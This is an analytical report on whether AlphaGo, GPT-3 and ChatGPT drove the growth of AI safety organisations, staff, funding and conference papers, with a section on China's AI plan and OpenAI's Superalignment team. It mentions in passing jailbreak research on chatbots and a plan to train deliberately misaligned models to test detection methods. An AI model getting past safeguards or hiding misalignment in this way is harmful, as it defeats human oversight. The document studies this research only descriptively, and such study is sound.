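Most MATS trainees stay in the field. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* surveyed people from early MATS programmes and found that 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing independent alignment research. MATS reported in 2025 that 80% of those who had finished before that year were working on AI safety or security, and in 2026 it gave 75% for those who had finished before 2026. The later figure includes people who had only recently finished, so the small fall does not necessarily mean that prospects have worsened.

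These figures allow a check on McAleese's headcount. Kidd said that 80% of MATS's 446 alumni, or about 357 people, had found permanent work in AI safety, including some independent researchers with grants. That would be 59% of the technical staff McAleese found. One programme that began in 2021 is unlikely to have trained so much of the field, so the headcount is probably too low, and MATS probably counts more kinds of work as AI safety than McAleese does.

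Many trainees would have entered the field without MATS. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, 37% said they would most likely have spent the winter on alignment research anyway, with or without a mentor. MATS may have improved these people's work or sped up their careers, but it didn't add them to the field.

BlueDot's 2022 course gives more direct evidence about ChatGPT's effect, because participants had stated their plans before the release. When the course began, 18 of the 342 participants were working on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 were doing so roughly full-time. Of the additional 105, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field.

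ChatGPT can't have given those 85 people the idea, but it may have helped them find jobs or kept some of them from dropping the plan. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without its course, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two measurements and could have had the same effect. The participants had also chosen to take a course on AI alignment, so they were much more likely than other people to have such plans already.

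### Safety papers at the main conferences

Papers show a clearer break than staff or organisations do. Most of the rise that Silva and Oduro found in safety's share of conference papers came after 2023. The share rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024.

The same jump appears in a separate classification of papers from three of these conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which are the largest in machine learning. They accepted 48 safety papers in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999, or 8.3% of their papers. The two classifications aren't fully independent, since both used DeepSeek models and similar definitions, but a mistake in the method would be unlikely to produce a jump in one particular year.

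The timing fits a response to ChatGPT, given how long papers take. Papers for ICLR 2023 were due in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and papers for NeurIPS 2023 were due in May 2023, less than six months after its release. A project that began because of ChatGPT would therefore usually have appeared in 2024. The number of safety papers at the three conferences grew by about 36% a year from 2020 to 2022 and was still doubling in 2025, which rules out a brief pulse. However, growth had already sped up in 2023, when most papers came too early to be a response to ChatGPT.

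ChatGPT and its successors could have made the field grow by giving researchers something new to study, as well as by raising alarm about AI. A doctoral student had few capable chatbots to test in 2021, but by 2023 could send questions to GPT-4 or download Meta's Llama models and examine their internal workings. Some of the new papers may therefore come from people who were no more worried about AI than before.

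### Why ETO finds only 2%

Estimates from ETO, the Georgetown data project, seem to contradict this picture. *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that AI safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023 and still made up only about 2% of all AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found 315% growth between 2017 and 2022 and the same share of about 2%. Both figures equal roughly 33% growth a year, and the earlier period ended only a month after ChatGPT's release.

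Three differences explain most of the conflict with the conference data:

- ETO uses a much broader definition. The most prominent topics in its data included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, which were well-established subjects before ChatGPT. It found about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. Silva and Oduro's narrower definition gives only 320 papers from 2020 to 2023, which would be less than 1% of ETO's total. Their number could triple without any visible effect on it.
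- ETO compares safety with AI research of every kind, in journals as well as at conferences, as long as it has an English title and abstract. That includes a great deal of applied work, such as using AI to read medical scans. Research on the newest language models is more common at the leading conferences.
- These ETO figures stop at the end of 2023, just before the jump in the conference data. ETO did find an especially big increase in 2023 compared with earlier years, so its data may contain the start of the same rise.

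A 2% share is also compatible with fast growth, because the rest of AI research was growing too. If safety papers and all AI papers both quadruple, the share stays the same.

In more recent data from ETO, the number of safety articles with American authors grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, while the number with Chinese authors grew by 365% and the number with Indian authors by 1,481%. If fear of advanced AI were driving growth in this broad category, one might expect faster growth in the United States, where most of the frontier labs and safety nonprofits are.

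However, the country figures may not be reliable enough to support that argument. The American share of safety articles was 40% in the edition for 2017 to 2022, 30% in the next and 21% in the latest. Consecutive editions overlap by five years, so such a steep fall is probably due in large part to changes in the underlying data, such as more articles with no country on record.

### New researchers or new labels?

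Many of the new safety papers probably come from people who were already machine learning researchers and moved to language models along with the rest of the field. Silva and Oduro count a paper on tricking an image classifier as reliability research, but a paper on tricking a language model as safety research. Someone who spent 2021 altering pictures to fool a classifier, and 2024 writing prompts that got past a chatbot's safeguards, would therefore enter the safety count without much change in their work or motives.

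The papers' topics support the same conclusion. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted were about understanding how models work, and only 18% were about attacking, defending, constraining or testing them. By 2025, the second group made up 60%. The annual total rose by 1,248 papers between those years, and this group accounts for about 760 of them. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and act, depends least on having a chatbot to study, and it grew only from about six papers to about eight.

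Most of the growth in safety papers clearly came from outside the organisations that McAleese counted, which helps explain why papers multiplied so much faster than staff. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The true number is somewhat higher, because a search of affiliations and acknowledgements misses some links.

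But relabelling in the narrow sense, where authors add a sentence about safety to an ordinary paper, can't explain the rise. Silva and Oduro removed papers in which safety was only a side note, which cut roughly three-quarters of the candidate papers from 2020 but only about a fifth of those from 2025. If authors had mostly been adding mentions of safety to their abstracts because it was fashionable, the proportion removed should have gone up. Judging whether safety is a side note is the least reliable part of their method, but the change is large.

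The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, according to McAleese. Anyone can add that label to their profile, so the increase is weak evidence that new people joined the field.

Researchers who switched to AI safety from other topics can still do useful work, since a good defence against chatbot misuse is just as useful if its inventor has never worried about catastrophe. But those who switched because language models were the most interesting thing to study may leave when something else interests them more. They have less reason to stay than someone who quit a job to join a safety nonprofit.

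## AlphaGo and the organisations founded in 2015 and 2016

AlphaGo's effect on the AI safety field is easier to test than ChatGPT's, because the field was tiny in early 2016 and no comparable release followed within months. The field was growing fast, but most of the decisions behind that growth came before the public had heard of AlphaGo. AlphaGo's match had a clearer effect in China, mainly on spending for industry and the military.

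### What came first

| Date | Event | Could AlphaGo have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | No |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk gives it $10 million for research | No |
| July 2015 | The institute awards its first grants from the gift | No |
| December 2015 | Cambridge announces the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and OpenAI's founders announce their company | No |
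| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind announces AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui | |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
| June 2016 | Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Possibly |
| August 2016 | Stuart Russell launches the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley | Possibly |
| Late 2016 | DeepMind hires most of its first safety researchers | Possibly |

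The Leverhulme Centre opened in October 2016, after AlphaGo, but its founders already had their £10 million grant by December 2015.

OpenAI's founders were discussing the idea by May 2015, so even a leak of AlphaGo's private win over Fan Hui that October could not explain why they started it.

### What the founders said

The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference wrote in an open letter that progress in AI had made research on its benefits and risks timely. They listed successes in speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering.

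Much of this progress came from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data. In 2012, a network from the University of Toronto made errors on about 15% of images in the ImageNet recognition contest, compared with 26% for the next best entry. In late 2013, DeepMind described a program that had learned to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Google bought the company the following month.

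These results came early enough to have influenced the organisations founded in 2015. They surprised mainly specialists, since few other people followed image-recognition contests. The open letter named no single breakthrough, so it is better evidence of a response to a trend than of a response to ImageNet or Atari.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was worried about advanced AI before *Superintelligence* or AlphaGo appeared. In May 2014 he and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, warned in a newspaper article that it could be the worst event in human history as well as the biggest. They mentioned self-driving cars, Siri and a computer's win at the quiz show Jeopardy! as early signs of what was coming.

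Musk's reasons are harder to establish. He publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014, five months before his $10 million gift, so the book probably influenced him. But he had also invested in DeepMind and could follow its work, and there is no way to tell how much Bostrom's arguments and DeepMind's results each influenced the gift.

In sworn testimony reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk traced OpenAI's founding to a discussion with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for valuing humanity's survival above AI's. Musk also recalled that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI.

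Musk gave this testimony more than ten years later, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its original purpose, so he had a reason to emphasise safety. He lost the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict doesn't settle whether he described the talk with Page accurately. An email from the time is better evidence. In May 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that somebody would almost certainly develop advanced AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did so first.

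Capability progress therefore helped to create OpenAI, but largely because its founders feared Google's lead. Google had that lead partly because it had bought DeepMind after the Atari results. The founders responded by building another AI lab, and very little of its early work was on safety.

### The budget test

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates annual spending by organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It counts money when the work takes place, not when a donor promises it.

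| Year | Spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 87% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | 60% |

In 2014, almost all AI safety funding went to two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and MIRI. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

If spending had grown by 87% again in 2016, it would have reached $6.15 million (3.28 × 3.28 ÷ 1.75). The actual estimate is about $0.4 million higher, so by this test AlphaGo accounts for at most that much of the 2016 spending.

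Grants awarded before AlphaGo could easily account for the difference. The estimates assume that recipients of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants spent none of the money that year and 37% of it in 2016. At that rate, $1.1 million of grants would produce the extra $0.4 million. The institute awarded about $7 million in July 2015, which would have added $2.6 million to spending in 2016. Without that money, the field would have spent about $4 million, only 21% more than the year before.

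Salaries are another possible explanation. The estimates put the cost of a researcher at an AI company at $300,000 a year, roughly ten times what a nonprofit might have paid the same person. Several important researchers moved from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI. Two such moves at the start of a year would add more than $500,000 to the field's spending without adding any researchers.

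But a single earlier growth rate is a very weak basis for a prediction. If the true figure for 2014 were 10% higher, the prediction for 2016 would be $5.6 million and the excess would be $1 million. If it were 10% lower, the prediction would be $6.8 million and actual spending would have fallen short of it. The result also depends on assuming that spending grew by a constant percentage, and two annual figures aren't enough to tell whether it grew that way or by a constant amount. Spending rose by $1.53 million in 2015, and another rise of that size would have brought it to only $4.81 million in 2016, so the excess would be $1.75 million.

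Any effect may also have come after 2016, because grants and hiring take time. However, the forecast for 2017 implied slower growth than in either of the two previous years, and a later estimate of $9 million implied growth of only 37%. The forecast was a very loose guess that left out a second round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, but it gives no sign of a delayed surge.

The largest grant that could be a delayed effect of AlphaGo is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI in 2017, about a year after the match. But Open Philanthropy was already interested in AI safety before the match, and had helped fund the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme. AlphaGo might still have made it willing to spend much more.

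Counts of papers also suggest that growth began earlier. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for work published between 1985 and 2019 and found a significant increase in research from 2015. Much of the work published in 2015 must have begun in 2014 or before. But their definition of AI safety is very broad, and interpretability contributed most to the growth. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, which few people concerned about superintelligence would have read. The count is therefore better evidence about machine learning in general than about the small field covered by the budget estimates.

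### Work that began after the match

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made the subject respectable among machine learning researchers by describing safety as a set of practical problems with existing methods. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. The introduction cites rapid progress in computer vision, video games, self-driving vehicles and Go. AlphaGo was thus part of the paper's case that the problems were timely, but the paper would have made just as much sense without it.

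Five months after the match, Russell launched his Berkeley centre with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. He had held his views since at least 2014, and a new university centre usually takes months to plan, though the match may have made the grant easier to approve.

The timing of DeepMind's hires best fits an AlphaGo effect. At the end of 2016, the company had between three and four full-time equivalents working on technical safety, and most of them had just arrived. That was probably the second-largest such group in the world, after MIRI's seven research fellows. But DeepMind's leaders had long taken the risk seriously. Shane Legg, a co-founder, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. The leaders may have decided to hire because of AlphaGo, or they may have found suitable people once the grants and new organisations of 2015 had enlarged the field.

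The match could still have influenced students who watched it and joined the field years later, and those students may have mattered more to the field than the grants made in 2016.

### Did AlphaGo cause China's AI plan?

In July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) calls AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol a turning point in how China saw AI. Two professors who had advised on the plan compared the defeat to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

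The comparison has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Ding took it from a New York Times article, and Quartz used the same article when it reported that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* also cites the article. All three therefore depend on the same two professors, whom the Times did not name.

Work on the plan began before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's best player, in May 2017, although the plan appeared less than two months after the match, as the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee points out in *AI Superpowers*. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) reports that a meeting on 1 September 2016 set up an expert committee for the project. By then, the science ministry had already asked the Chinese Academy of Engineering to draft a strategy for leading in AI by 2030,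 the same target year as in the final plan.

Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible trigger, since it came about six months before the committee met. That is about how long a government alarmed by the result might take to ask its experts for a plan. The Chinese plan also resembles, in places, two reports on AI strategy that the White House published in October 2016. Those reports could have shaped the plan, but they probably did not prompt it, because the committee already existed by then.

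China also had AI policies before AlphaGo. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from May 2015, gave priority to smart manufacturing. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats it as one of the two core documents of that strategy. Internet Plus, a policy for spreading internet technology through the economy, followed in July 2015. AI was only its 11th item, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. The government's three-year AI plan, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*, came out in May 2016, two months after the AlphaGo match, but officials wrote it to carry out Internet Plus. Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets, as New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes.

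The government didn't change its priorities immediately either. In July 2016, four months after the match, it announced 15 large science and technology projects for the period to 2030, none of them on AI. It added AI as the 16th in February 2017.

AlphaGo did give Chinese researchers a good opportunity to make proposals they had other reasons to make. A policy proposal in a Chinese science journal, *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016), begins with the 4–1 result and the unprecedented public attention it brought, then turns to deep learning, foreign companies' investments and the two 2015 policies. This is roughly what Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) attributes the plan to China's tradition of central planning and the science ministry's wish to regain influence, and does not mention AlphaGo.

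AlphaGo probably helped turn AI from one item in several of China's industrial policies into a national priority sooner than would otherwise have happened. China would probably have had a national AI plan within a few years anyway, given its existing policies and its close attention to American ones.

The effect on military thinking is better documented. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI published between 1988 and 2022. Interest was minimal until 2015, and the most cited and most downloaded article is about how AlphaGo worked and what it could mean for war. According to CNAS, a publication from the Chinese military's joint command centre argued months after the match that AlphaGo had shown AI's potential for command decisions. But Chinese strategists were also reacting to the Third Offset, a 2014 American strategy for keeping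 a military lead through new technology, so AlphaGo doesn't explain all of the rise in interest.

Very little of this response concerned AI safety. The 2017 plan called for laws, ethical standards and "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, but its numerical targets were for industry, including a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030. A month before the plan came out, the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for AI companies. That is more than 700 times what the whole AI safety field spent in 2016, although the money was only promised and would have taken years to spend. An impressive display of AI can lead a government to compete, and people made this argument again after DeepSeek R1.

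Some Chinese researchers did take up safety. Ding describes a 2017 book from the research institute of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, that calls for strong regulation of AI and discusses the Asilomar AI Principles in detail. The principles came out of a January 2017 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, which had brought researchers to Puerto Rico a year before AlphaGo.

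## GPT-3 and the organisations founded in 2020 and 2021

GPT-3 arguably changed the AI safety field more than AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol did, although far fewer people noticed it than had watched the match. It came out in May 2020, and by the end of 2021 four well-known organisations had started: EleutherAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Redwood Research. Only EleutherAI began mainly because of GPT-3. Anthropic grew out of a dispute inside OpenAI that went back to 2017, and ARC's founder had long planned to return to theoretical work.

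### What specialists saw

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in much the same way as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but made it over 100 times larger. Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could type in 10 to 100 worked examples, such as questions with their answers, and add a new question at the end. The model would often answer it correctly without any change to its parameters.

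GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA when given no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was a record among models that could not look anything up, including earlier ones trained specially for the test. GPT-3 could also add three-digit numbers and write news articles that people had trouble telling from human ones. It still did badly on some reading comprehension tests.

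OpenAI's own researchers had reason to expect much of this. Four months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, changes with its size. With enough data and training, they found:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of about 5%. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many, and 117^−0.076 is about 0.70, so the formula implied a loss roughly 30% lower.

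Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off, though they noted that it must eventually do so. The formula predicts only the loss, so nobody could have used it to predict that a model would learn arithmetic. GPT-3 was evidence that a lower loss brought useful new skills. Anyone who accepted both results could expect the next model to be better, as long as somebody paid for the computing.

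Most people could not try GPT-3 at first because OpenAI offered it only in a private test. EleutherAI joked in July 2021 that "the entire ML [machine learning] world is unimpressed". *2024 AI reflections*, a later blog post, describes small online communities wondering for more than two years why nobody else cared. Enthusiasts may exaggerate how much others ignored them, but AI researchers' forecasts barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which also suggests that GPT-3 made little impression on most researchers.

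### EleutherAI's free copy

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters, so in July 2020 a group of mostly software engineers and hobbyists set out to build a version that anyone could download. They met on Discord, a chat service, and one of them already had free access to Google's AI chips. On 1 January 2021 they published the Pile, a large collection of training text. The next day they announced that CoreWeave, a cloud company, would lend them chips in return for prominent acknowledgement and a public model. Later that year they released GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version closest to it in size.

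EleutherAI wrote in its July 2021 history that safety research had always been a primary motivation, since outsiders cannot study models that companies keep private. The same history describes the start as a tinkering project for bored people during a pandemic. Safety probably mattered to some of the founders, but GPT-3 and a supply of free chips seem enough to explain why the project began. The group also brought new people to AI safety, including an engineer who wrote that he first started thinking about the subject because of the group's interest in it.

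### The split at OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with six colleagues in December 2020 to start Anthropic. He and three other founders, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, had worked on both the scaling paper and GPT-3. Because they had helped produce this advance, it can't have surprised them the way ChatGPT later surprised the public.

The public statements from OpenAI and Anthropic were polite. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that the group's project would probably involve less product development and more research. In May 2021, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) reported that the split followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Anthropic (2021) did not mention a dispute when it announced its first funding that month. It listed GPT-3 and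 scaling laws among its team's earlier research, and planned to make large models more reliable and easier to understand.

The journalist Kevin Roose published a much fuller account in The Atlantic in September 2026, after interviewing more than 150 people. 龙 summarises it in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. In 2017, OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money by having governments bid for rights to its future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Amodei objected in an email that December that the plan would intensify an arms race. OpenAI says it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei also argued in a 26-page internal essay that year that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale. So he held both his view of scaling and his doubts about OpenAI's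 leaders more than two years before GPT-3.

Over the next three years he came to distrust Sam Altman and to object to OpenAI's shift toward commercial work. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of Roose's article, adds that the seven used a private chat before leaving to plan whom to recruit, where to find money and how many chips they would need.

A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by To Vima, reports that the founders left over safety but also fought over power and credit. Anthropic markets itself as the safer company, so its founders have a reason to remember the split as a matter of principle. The 2017 email is less open to this doubt, because Amodei wrote it when he had no rival company to promote.

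GPT-3 still mattered, partly because it gave the two sides more to fight about. OpenAI's first commercial product sold access to GPT-3, and Amodei complained that Altman had shown him a list of approved test customers while withholding a longer one. GPT-3 also made it easier for Anthropic's founders to raise money, because they could point to a model they had built and a formula suggesting that bigger ones would be better. Anthropic first raised $124 million, about one and a half times what Open Philanthropy gave for technical safety in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the investment and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both were already major funders of AI safety, so they didn't need GPT-3 as evidence that the problem was real.

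Amodei also feared that Altman and OpenAI would control the most powerful AI, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information. OpenAI's founders had a similar fear about Google in 2015 and also responded by starting a lab.

### ARC and Redwood

Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, left at the end of January 2021 and announced ARC in April. Days after the announcement, he said in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that he had left mainly to do more theoretical research. He had generally expected to return to it, and would probably have left sooner if a colleague's departure had not made him the team's manager.

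Christiano said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left OpenAI around the same time as others. Many of the people he talked to there had gone, so he had less reason to stay. But he remained enthusiastic about the company's alignment work and told people who liked that kind of research that OpenAI still seemed a good place for it. He did not mention GPT-3 as a reason for leaving.

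Redwood's leaders gave organisational reasons for their work. In October 2021 they argued that researchers would do more for alignment at an institution devoted to it, and said they wanted to do valuable work that would not have happened elsewhere. Buck Shlegeris, then chief technology officer, very roughly estimated that 100 people were working on alignment because they feared an existential catastrophe, and that another 30 to 100 would start if the right institutions existed. He also guessed that researchers had done less than half of the alignment work possible with existing models. By that reasoning, new institutions would have helped the field more than another advance like GPT-3.

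Redwood's funding is hard to separate from its plans, because its board included Christiano, who had suggested one of its first projects, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's largest funder. Open Philanthropy was therefore helping to run the new organisation as well as responding to its application for funding.

| | GPT-3 or scaling | Disagreement within OpenAI | Available money | Earlier plans |
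|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Main reason | None, as the founders were outsiders | Free computing | None known |
| Anthropic | Gave the founders a research plan and a reputation | Main reason | $124 million by May 2021 | Amodei's views on scale dated from 2017 |
| ARC | Not a stated reason | Indirect, through colleagues leaving | Little needed at first | Main reason |
| Redwood | Provided a type of model to study | None known | $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 | Some research ideas came from Christiano |

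ARC had received only a little over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. Theoretical research needs far less computing than training large models, so ARC could have started when funding was much scarcer, but Anthropic could not have. Funding was plentiful in 2021, partly because of the cryptocurrency boom, and this probably affected how large the new groups became more than whether their founders wanted to start them.

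### Experiments move to language models

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated its ideas in 2016 with an imaginary cleaning robot. A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers tested training from human preferences on simulated robots and Atari games. By 2021, safety researchers were increasingly running their experiments on language models.

Redwood's first large project, which Shlegeris (2021) described in *Redwood Research's current project*, is typical. The team took a model that continued stories and tried to stop it from ever describing an injury. People looked for story openings that led the model to describe one, and the team trained it on those failures. Stories about injuries are harmless, but the researchers hoped to learn how to remove a behaviour completely, which would matter a great deal in a more powerful system. Daniel Ziegler, a member of the team, had worked on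 GPT-3.

Anthropic also concentrated on language models. When it raised another $580 million in 2022, largely from FTX's leaders, it reported that it had partly worked out the computations inside small language models and had trained large ones to be more "helpful and harmless". EleutherAI's free models let people outside the labs do similar work.

GPT-3 sped up the shift towards experiments but did not start it. Ziegler and other OpenAI researchers had already trained GPT-2 on human preferences in 2019. Not every safety group made the shift, since ARC stayed with theory.

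Funders' forecasts changed more slowly. In 2016, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2021, he put the chance of this happening by 2036, the same date, at more than 10%. In 2020, his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated a 50% chance by about 2050. She moved that date to about 2040 in 2022, but by then she had also seen two years of newer models. Open Philanthropy's large safety grants in 2021 therefore don't seem to have depended on a sudden change in its forecasts.

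### Did Anthropic make the problem worse?

Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI was handling a dangerous technology badly, and they started a lab to develop the same technology. Amodei's stated goal at the launch was research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", so capability was part of the plan from the beginning. Critics object that another strong lab pushes its rivals to move faster, and that calling it a safety company makes the race look more respectable.

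Anthropic replies that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to them, and that a careful company at the frontier can influence its competitors and the law. Anthropic showed some restraint early on. It had a version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

Christiano defended his own work on similar grounds. He thought he was a small part of the effort to advance AI and a much larger part of the effort to make it safe, so any speed-up he caused would matter less than his safety research. A reader replied that if safety researchers are right about AI where most of the field is wrong, they may speed it up out of proportion to their numbers. Amodei's early bet on scale is a good example. Christiano also acknowledged that alignment techniques could hasten dangerous AI by making systems useful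 enough to sell. Training from human feedback, which both men had helped to develop, later helped make ChatGPT popular.

In 2021, Anthropic could fairly answer that its founders would otherwise have built the next model at OpenAI, so the split mostly moved their skills from one lab to another. That answer is much weaker now that the company has thousands of employees and, according to Z Finance, reported annualised revenue of $70 billion. Some of its own staff have also made the objection. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left in September 2026 and accused AI companies of racing towards superintelligence.

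Anthropic has clearly advanced AI capabilities. Whether its safety research makes up for that depends mostly on how much of the research would have happened at OpenAI or Google DeepMind anyway, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### The four groups in 2026

All four organisations still exist, but Anthropic is now far larger than the other three combined. The 2025 figures below come from McAleese, and the one for Anthropic is probably too low.

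| | Early size | Technical safety staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Volunteers, 2020 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 7 who left OpenAI together, 2020 | 40 |
| ARC | 1 person, April 2021 | 4 |
| Redwood | 10 staff, October 2021 | 10 |

About 12 other former OpenAI researchers had reportedly joined Anthropic by June 2021, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021). Even if McAleese missed several hundred safety researchers at Anthropic, most of the company's staff would not be safety researchers, so counting every employee as part of the safety field would greatly exaggerate the field's growth.

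EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023 and now works on interpretability, testing and the safety of freely available models. Redwood will probably grow because it has a large new grant from Coefficient Giving. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still does theoretical research, now on formal explanations of how neural networks behave. METR, which began as part of ARC, had 31 staff in 2025, almost eight times as many as ARC.

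## Frontier lab safety teams from 2023 on

Frontier labs see their new models months before the public does and have money to hire, so their safety teams should be among the first to grow after a sudden advance. OpenAI announced a big safety team in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but staffed it largely with people who already worked on the subject and closed it ten months later. Labs rarely publish how many people or chips they assign to safety, so many of the available figures come from former employees and anonymous sources.

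### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, less than four months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and gave themselves four years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, then run it with huge amounts of computing power to align stronger systems. To test their methods, the researchers would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the methods detected the misalignment.

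The timing fits a response to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but OpenAI gave neither as a reason in its announcement. It said only that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade. OpenAI also wanted to keep its researchers, having already lost one group to Anthropic. Leike later called the initiative "a pretty effective retention tool" in a New Yorker investigation that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

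Few of the team's members seem to have been new to safety work. Leike said at the time that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Others came from elsewhere in the company, and OpenAI advertised for more people. The team had about 25 people at the end, but counting them all as growth caused by ChatGPT would include many who had moved from other teams at OpenAI.

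The larger promise was about computing power. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people familiar with the team, who said that it never got anything close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant:

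- 20% in each of the four years;
- 5% a year for four years;
- 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it actually received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest chips. The researchers believe OpenAI kept better hardware for profitable work, but OpenAI disputes this.

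These figures are far below what the first reading requires, but closer to what the second requires. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, while the 1% to 2% seems to be a share of a growing total. If that total had doubled, 2% of it would equal 4% of the July 2023 amount, not far below 5% a year. The third reading would allow for 1% or 2% at the start, but OpenAI closed the team within its first year. The promise also covered other teams' work on superintelligence, and there are no public figures for how much computing power those teams used. Still, when Leike complained, chief technology officer Mira Murati reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

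ChatGPT may have helped cause both the promise and the failure to keep it. Its success made controlling future systems seem more urgent, but also meant that OpenAI needed chips to serve millions of customers and train the next product. OpenAI's safety team had to compete with those uses for chips, which a university safety team doesn't have to do.

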